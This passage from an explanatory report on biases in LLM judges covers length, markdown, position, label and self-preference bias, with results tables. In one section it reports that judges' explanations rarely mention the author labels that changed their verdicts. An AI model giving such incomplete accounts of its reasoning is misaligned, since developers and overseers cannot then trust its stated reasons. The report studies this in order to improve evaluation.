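None of the prompts reliably reduced length bias. Step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from neutral to clearly favouring longer answers. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to treat the longer answer as more thorough. Step-by-step reasoning did reduce the preference for markdown, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

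### Is a preference for markdown a bias?

In Soumik's study, the preference for markdown was the largest bias for every judge except Llama, whose length bias was slightly larger. Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a second annotator also judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, but agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, so they had no strong shared preference.

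Gemini Pro chose the markdown version on 97% of the same pairs, Gemini Flash on 90%, Claude on 83%, Llama on 73% and GPT-4o on 53%. These figures aren't fully comparable with the annotators' because the judges could call a tie and the annotators never did. Llama chose prose on only 3% of the pairs, so when it picked a winner, it chose markdown 96% of the time. GPT-4o did so 57% of the time, the same as the annotators.

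The preference also depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Claude and Gemini Pro chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no net preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, with a score of −0.45. Headings and lists suit a worked solution better than a story, so some of the preference may be reasonable. Each of these scores is based on ten questions.

Soumik contrasts the markdown scores with position bias, which was at most 0.04 in any judge. That comparison understates position bias because the position test used identical answers, which even strongly biased judges often rate as ties. On real MT-Bench pairs, the order clearly mattered. GPT-4o's tie rate was 4% when Soumik showed it one order, and 21% when he showed it both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

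Judges can strongly prefer the formatted version of two equal answers and still usually choose a correct answer over a better-formatted wrong one. Yin and colleagues added typeset equations, step headings and labels to wrong answers and left the correct answers as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer on 97.6% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b on 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B on 91.2%. Warning the judges about formatting slightly lowered all three figures. Having each judge review its own verdict for bias in a second pass raised them to 98.4%, 97.2% and 95.6%. Formatting, like position, seems to matter most when the judge finds little other difference between the answers.

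### Nine strategies and the gains that survived

Soumik also tested whether better prompts or extra calls bring judges closer to the gold labels. The nine strategies were:

- a plain prompt that asks for a verdict with reasoning, which served as the baseline
- an order swap, with conflicting verdicts counted as a tie
- three runs of one judge at different levels of randomness, with a majority vote
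- a vote among judges from different model families
- a scoring rubric
- step-by-step reasoning before the verdict
- a reference answer
- a "combined budget" method, which puts the rubric and the step-by-step reasoning in one prompt and runs it in both orders
- a fuller combination of the other methods.

The main comparison covers the baseline and four of the others. Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the gold label, first on 400 MT-Bench pairs and then on about 200 LLMBar pairs.

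| Judge | Baseline | Order swap | Rubric | Step by step | Combined budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.0 / 84.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 60.0 / 74.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 64.0 / 71.9 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 67.2 / 58.5 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
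| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 82.0 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

(The losses from the order swap on LLMBar run from 1.5 to 11.1 points here, a little smaller than the 3 to 13 that the paper gives in its text.)

Testing four strategies on five judges gives 20 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about one of the 20 would look significant even if no strategy had an effect. Soumik therefore applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

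On MT-Bench, the two largest gains, 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini Flash, both came from the combined method and survive the correction. The third-largest, Claude's gain of 7.3 points from step-by-step reasoning, is less certain. Soumik's paper gives the number of surviving gains as three in some places, including the journal abstract, and two in others, because the result depends on the test. The third gain has p = 0.0009 in a regression that uses all the strategies at once, but p = 0.004 in McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that one prompt got right and the other got wrong. The third threshold is 0.05/18, or 0.0028, so the gain survives under the regression but not under McNemar's test.

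Gemini Flash also gained 4.7 points from the order swap, and Llama gained 4.5 from the combined method, but both gains were significant only before the correction. Nothing clearly helped Gemini Pro or GPT-4o, although 400 pairs may be too few to detect an improvement of less than four or five points.

Much of the strategies' effect was on how often the judge called a tie. People called 97 of the 400 MT-Bench pairs a tie. Gemini Flash called only 17 at baseline and 65 with the combined method, so more of its ties could match people's. But Claude called 98 at baseline, evidently often on the wrong pairs, and only 50 with the combined method.

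On LLMBar, where a tie is never correct, Llama lost 13 points with the combined method, and this loss holds after the correction. The losses from the order swap for Gemini Pro, GPT-4o and Llama also hold. The only gain on LLMBar that holds is Claude's 13 points from step-by-step reasoning. A developer who wants to copy the setup in the best row of the MT-Bench results should first check how many real ties to expect.

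The combined method attracted attention partly because of its cost. With it, Gemini Flash had the highest agreement of any judge on MT-Bench at about $0.001 per pair, while Claude had slightly lower agreement at about $0.015. But all five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer judges and the kind of extra text

More recent tests suggest that judges react differently to obvious filler than to text that sounds informative. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler, but chose the longer answer every time when the extra text was an authoritative-sounding elaboration that added nothing.

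The researchers then tested 15 judges on answers assembled from true and false statements, with quality defined as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. They added empty elaborations to some answers, chosen without regard to quality. A positive coefficient means that the judge favoured the elaborated answers. The coefficient was +1.78 for Llama-3.1-8B and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured answers without elaborations, with a coefficient of −0.50.

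These numbers depend partly on the model's assumptions, so they are better for ranking judges than for measuring any one of them. The Opus figure also comes from a single set of 30 answers. The practical effect was clear for cheap judges. For the five most biased judges that were still competent, naive counting of wins found 50% to 80% of the five best answers, and correcting for elaboration raised this by 20 to 32 points. For most of the stronger judges, naive counting already found all five.

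In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges have moved from rewarding padding to penalizing it. Earlier tests, including the CALM benchmark they built on, had padded only the worse answer. A judge that penalizes padding looks unbiased, or even unusually accurate, on such a test because the unpadded answer is always the better one. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better answer as well.

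All five 2026 language models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed a length bias even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Padding the better answer changed their verdicts more often than repeating the same prompt did, by more than 5 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo still rewarded padding, as it had in the MT-Bench test.

Some of those changed verdicts may be defensible. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent, an advantage that padding may have removed. The results of Yin and colleagues' length test are also ambiguous, because the longer answers were always wrong and a judge biased against length would have scored well. A test of length bias in a current judge therefore needs to lengthen the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others, and it should use convincing elaboration as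 well as filler.

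## Name bias: labels, authors and brands

A judge's verdict can also depend on what the prompt calls each response. The judge may favour a response because of a neutral label, such as "Assistant A", which carries no information about the author, or because of a stated author, such as a human expert or a well-known model. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own text, can occur without any names, because the judge may respond to its own style. These effects are easy to confuse, and an ordinary order swap does not separate them.

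### Separating the label from the position

The default MT-Bench template always labels the first answer "Assistant A", even after a tester swaps the answers. A judge that always chooses the first answer therefore gives the same verdicts, in both orders, as a judge that always chooses "Assistant A".

The split between position (b) and content (q) used earlier needs one more term, a, for the pull towards the label "Assistant A". For two responses X and Y, the judge's preference for whichever comes first is then:

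| First response | Its label | Preference for the first response |
|---|---|---|
| X | Assistant A | b + a + q |
| Y | Assistant A | b + a − q |
| X | Assistant B | b − a + q |
| Y | Assistant B | b − a − q |

An ordinary swap covers only the top two rows, which give q and the sum b + a. A tester who wants b and a separately also has to change the labels.

Zheng and colleagues did this with a prompt variant called "rename", on the same 80 pairs of very similar answers they used to test for position bias.

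| Judge | Consistent, default → renamed | Favoured first | Favoured second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% → 56.2% | 75.0% → 11.2% | 0.0% → 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 51.2% | 50.0% → 38.8% | 1.2% → 6.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 66.2% | 30.0% → 28.7% | 5.0% → 5.0% |

Renaming the assistants reduced the number of pairs on which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer from 60 to nine, so most of its apparent position bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming changed GPT-4's results by a net of one pair, so its bias depended on position.

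The paper doesn't give the new names, so it's unclear how much of Claude's bias came from the label. If the researchers exchanged A and B, the default prompt measures position bias plus label bias (b + a), and the renamed prompt measures b − a. Claude's net lean towards the first answer went from +75 points to −17.5, which would make b about 29 points and a about 46. If Claude had no preference between the new names, its position bias was a mild lean towards the second answer, and the label accounted for even more. Both calculations are rough, because percentages of verdicts don't add up as neatly as logits. The letter A is also the verdict token in this template, so Claude may have preferred writing "A" to writing "B" whatever the assistants were called.

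A tester who only wants a fair comparison can often ignore the distinction between position bias and label preference, because averaging over an ordinary swap cancels their sum, b + a. But the verdict on a pair flips with the swap whenever |b + a| > |q|, so a strong label preference in the same direction as the position bias produces many more contradictory verdicts.

### Names that move with the response

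Swapping the order of the responses doesn't cancel a preference for a stated author, just as it doesn't cancel a preference for length. If the prompt attributes X to a human and Y to a language model, X has the human label in both orders. The tester has to swap the labels instead and leave the responses in place.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, ran this test with six judges in February 2026. It is the only pairwise experiment among the three 2026 label studies described here. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations of factual topics, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The prompt gave the two responses, followed by an invented statement about where each came from. The researchers then swapped the two statements and asked again.

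Their tables report a net shift:

shift = P(first response wins | it has label 1) − P(first response wins | it has label 2).

If the first story wins 60 of 100 comparisons with the human label and 35 with the language-model label, the shift is 25 points. At least 25 of the 100 verdicts changed, and more may have, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows the shift on LitBench in percentage points, followed by the percentage of explanations that mentioned the label.

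| Judge | Human over language model | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 / 0 | 16 / 0 | 8 / 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 / 0 | 9 / 1 | 19 / 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 / 1.5 | 31 / 0 | 35 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 / 0 | 29 / 5 | 74 / 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 / 0 | 71 / 0 | 65 / 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 46 / 5.5 |

Every judge favoured the human, recent and educated labels. Judges also tended to favour authors described as old over those described as young, by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku and 7 for Gemini. Neither gender nor ethnicity had a consistent effect, and the shifts for gender ranged from −6 to +4.

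The human label mattered less on the factual questions, where it shifted the verdicts of GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen3 and Llama by only 6 or 7 points. With 100 pairs, a shift that small is weak evidence of bias in any one judge. An "expert" label moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 18 points against a response of unknown origin, while a plain human label moved them by 7.

Some of these preferences would be reasonable if the labels were true. A judge that can't check a medical claim might sensibly trust an expert's answer, and a 2025 explanation of genetics is probably more accurate than one from 1950. Labels are less relevant to stories, since an author's limited schooling doesn't make a story worse. Yet the average shift, regardless of direction, was larger on LitBench (about 23 points) than on ELI5 (18). Judges may rely more on labels when they find less in the text to base a decision on, much as they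 rely on position when two responses are close in quality. These judges are older, though, and the shifts may not be the same size in current ones.

### Model names and identities in CALM

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested name bias as part of CALM, a benchmark that covers 12 kinds of bias and whose data Lukassen and colleagues later reused. One pairwise test replaced anonymous model names with well-known ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama-7B. Another added a statement about the identity of one response's author, for example that the author was a refugee or HIV positive.

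They also repeated the original prompt unchanged, to allow for random variation. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Judge | Same prompt repeated | Model names shown | Identity stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 86.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 86.8 | 81.4 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
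| Qwen2-72B | 90.4 | 87.7 | 82.6 |

With model names in the prompt, 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts changed, but just as many changed when the prompt was repeated (first column), so the 14% isn't evidence of name bias. For the other five judges, names changed 3 to 6 percentage points more verdicts than repetition did. This effect is modest, and the measure doesn't record the direction of the changes, so it doesn't show whether the judges favoured the more famous model.

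Stating an identity had a much larger effect on ChatGPT and none on Claude 3.5 or GPT-4 Turbo. This comparison is less exact because the identity test used 150 pairs and the repeat test used 439. Ye and colleagues found that most judges reacted most strongly to female and refugee authors, while Marioriyad and colleagues found no steady effect of gender. The wording may explain the difference, because CALM stated only one author's identity, which could make identity seem relevant, while the later study labelled both authors.

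### Explanations that leave out the label

Judges in the pairwise label study rarely mentioned the labels that had changed their verdicts. Across all the labels, about 10% of explanations on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench mentioned the label. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts shifted by 71 points towards stories dated 2025, and none of its explanations mentioned the date.

When the researchers swapped the education labels, Qwen3's verdict changed on at least 74% of story pairs, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Even if all of those mentions came from pairs whose verdict changed, at most 18% (13/74) of the explanations for those pairs mentioned the real cause.

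The format of the reply may be partly responsible. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a JSON record with the selected response first, followed by a brief reason why it was better. The judge therefore gave a direct verdict and justified it afterwards, although they describe the explanations as chains of thought. An explain-first prompt might produce more mentions.

A mention of a label doesn't prove that it affected the verdict either. On ELI5, 46% of Qwen3's explanations mentioned the authors' ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Most of the mentions on ELI5 came from two judges, Qwen3 and Gemma, whose explanations mentioned labels far less often on LitBench. The rate of mentions therefore depends on the model and the task, and a developer can't use it to estimate the bias.

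In their case studies, Ye and colleagues also found that judges stated some biases openly but not others. Judges said they preferred an answer because of its citations, even when the citations were fake. But when they scored refined answers higher, they never gave the refinement as a reason. Both studies suggest that reading explanations is a poor way to detect name bias. Swapping the names and counting the changed verdicts is more reliable, as long as the developer also repeats the original prompt.

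### Self-preference without a label

A judge may favour its own text even if the prompt contains no names. It is hard to show that this is bias, because the judge may rate all texts highly, or its own text may really be better.

Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that LLM judges gave six models with the win rates that people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that their data couldn't show whether judges are biased towards their own answers. A controlled test would require rewriting one model's answer in another's style without changing its quality, which is hard.

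CALM tested for self-preference with pointwise scores, comparing the score a judge gave its own answer with the average score other judges gave the same answer. Five of the six judges scored their own answers higher than the others did, by 3.6% to 9.4%, and ChatGPT scored its own 16.6% lower. This comparison controls for the quality of the answer but not for the judge's general severity. A judge that gives every answer a high score would appear to prefer its own, and ChatGPT may just give every answer a low score.

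*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) controlled for both severity and quality. It also removed writing style as a factor by having models select story ingredients instead of writing text. Each of ten models chose 20 ingredients from a shared list of 200 single sentences about events, characters, settings and style, and did this 30 times. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without knowing which model had made each one.

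Although the selections had no style to recognise, a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The researchers therefore estimated

score = constant + β · own + judge + selector + selection,

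where "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection, and the last three terms allow for severe judges, good selectors and repeated scores of the same selection. With all ten judges, β was 0.18 points. After the researchers excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, β was 0.003.

They also kept all ten judges and let β differ between them, and again found no significant average self-preference. But β varied widely between judges, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points. If β averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third of judges would favour or penalise their own work by more than half a point, so the average result doesn't show that any particular judge is unbiased.

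The design may also have removed the cause of the bias. If judges favour their own text because its phrasing is familiar, a test that removes the phrasing won't show it. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used ordinary prose in November and did find self-preference. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote a text for each of 30 briefs, and three judges from the same companies scored all 90 texts from 0 to 10. Popov predicted each judge's score for its own family's text from how severely that judge scored in general and how the other judges scored that writer. Under a neutral filename, GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's texts 0.28 lower.

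With only three judges and three writers, some of the apparent generosity toward a judge's own family may have another cause. A judge that gives one rival unusually low scores is predicted to be more severe overall, which makes its normal scores for its own family look generous. Still, Gemini's excess was positive on all 30 briefs and GPT's on 29, so these tendencies are consistent.

Both experiments used pointwise scores, and in a pairwise comparison the judge's severity would affect both responses equally. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied pairwise judges in *UDA* and report large preferences, including for a judge's own outputs, that vary between judges. Their correction makes judges disagree less, but that alone doesn't show that the corrected verdicts are better.

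### Telling a judge which text is its own

Chae and colleagues then tested the label separately from the true author. For each judge, they matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored almost equally. The judge scored every selection again, once labeled as its own and once labeled as another language model's, so half of the labels were false.

| True author | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
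|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.48–4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48–4.50 |

The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, and the true author made no measurable difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Compared with the earlier scores without labels, six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for selections labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for those labeled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered those labeled as its own by less.

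The labels never named a model, so a brand's reputation can't explain the result. When the researchers repeated the experiment with full research proposals instead of story ingredients, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

This test was also pointwise, and none of these studies showed a judge the two labels side by side. If the shifts carried over to a pairwise prompt, they would mostly decide pairs that the judge otherwise scored within half a point of each other.

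### Filenames and context

Popov's study mainly tested a less obvious label, the filename. The judges scored identical text under names such as "Document.md", "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". The first experiment used four texts that Popov had written without help from a language model, and each judge scored every combination of text and filename 152 times. The larger experiment used 90 texts and eight filenames, and each judge scored every combination 12 times.

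In the larger experiment, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the filename contained a model's name instead of a person's. When a judge scored its own text, labeling it with the judge's own model family instead of a rival's raised the score by 0.16 points for Gemini and 0.02 for GPT, with no clear effect for Claude.

The effects on some individual texts were larger than these averages. In the initial experiment, Claude scored texts with "Claude" in the filename 0.10 points lower on average than the same texts with a rival's name. But it scored a sample exam answer 0.75 higher and a book extract 0.56 lower.

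Popov divided the variation caused by filenames into a lasting part, which is the same for every text, and a part that depends on the text:

lasting share = σ²(filename) / [σ²(filename) + σ²(filename × text)].

For Claude on the four human-written texts, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the lasting part and 0.22 for the context-dependent part, so the lasting part made up about 20% of the variance. On the 90 texts, its share was 18% for Claude, 64% for GPT and 63% for Gemini. Popov concludes that the context-dependent part is often the stronger one, but on the larger set this is true only of Claude.

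The effect also depended on how the text reached the model. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, "Claude" in the filename raised the score Claude Sonnet gave by 0.69 points when the text and filename arrived in a prompt through the main study's service. When Claude Opus passed the same material to Sonnet, the difference was 0.01, and with an uploaded file it was −0.28. The follow-up used only one text and one judge, but it supports Bellibatlu and colleagues' advice to measure a judge again in the system where it will run.

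### Removing, changing and shuffling names

The surest way to keep a judge from favoring certain stated authors is to remove the names before the judge sees them. Popov suggests scrambling all metadata, since even a filename can affect a score. Signatures and sentences in which a model introduces itself also need to be removed or scrambled. In CALM's automatic check, a model looks for possible sources of bias in a judging prompt. Claude 3.5 detected the model names in 96% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in only 48%, so a simple text search for known names may work better.

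Removing names doesn't stop self-preference, which Popov measured under a neutral filename. Ye and colleagues recommend using different models to write and to judge. Another option is to disguise the text's origin, the subject of a 2026 paper by Mahbub and Feng. Chae and colleagues say it is still an open question whether hiding authorship works reliably across settings. They add that in self-refinement, where a model improves its own drafts, the prompt may reveal the author by design. In that case, a developer could leave out any statement that the draft is the model's own.

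Neutral labels are better than real names, but they can also bias a judge. Claude-v1 preferred "Assistant A" even though the prompt included an instruction not to favour certain names. Ye and colleagues recommend instructing judges to ignore identity, but the Claude-v1 result is a reason not to rely on such instructions.

A developer can also shuffle the labels independently of the order, so that "Assistant B" comes first in half of the prompts. Assigning the labels at random needs no extra calls, but covering all four combinations of order and label takes four calls per pair. The program has to record both the order and the labels, or it will credit some verdicts to the wrong response. None of these studies tests shuffling as a remedy, though the rename experiment suggests that it would have made little difference to GPT-4 and a large difference to Claude-v1. None of them repeats that experiment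 on a current judge.
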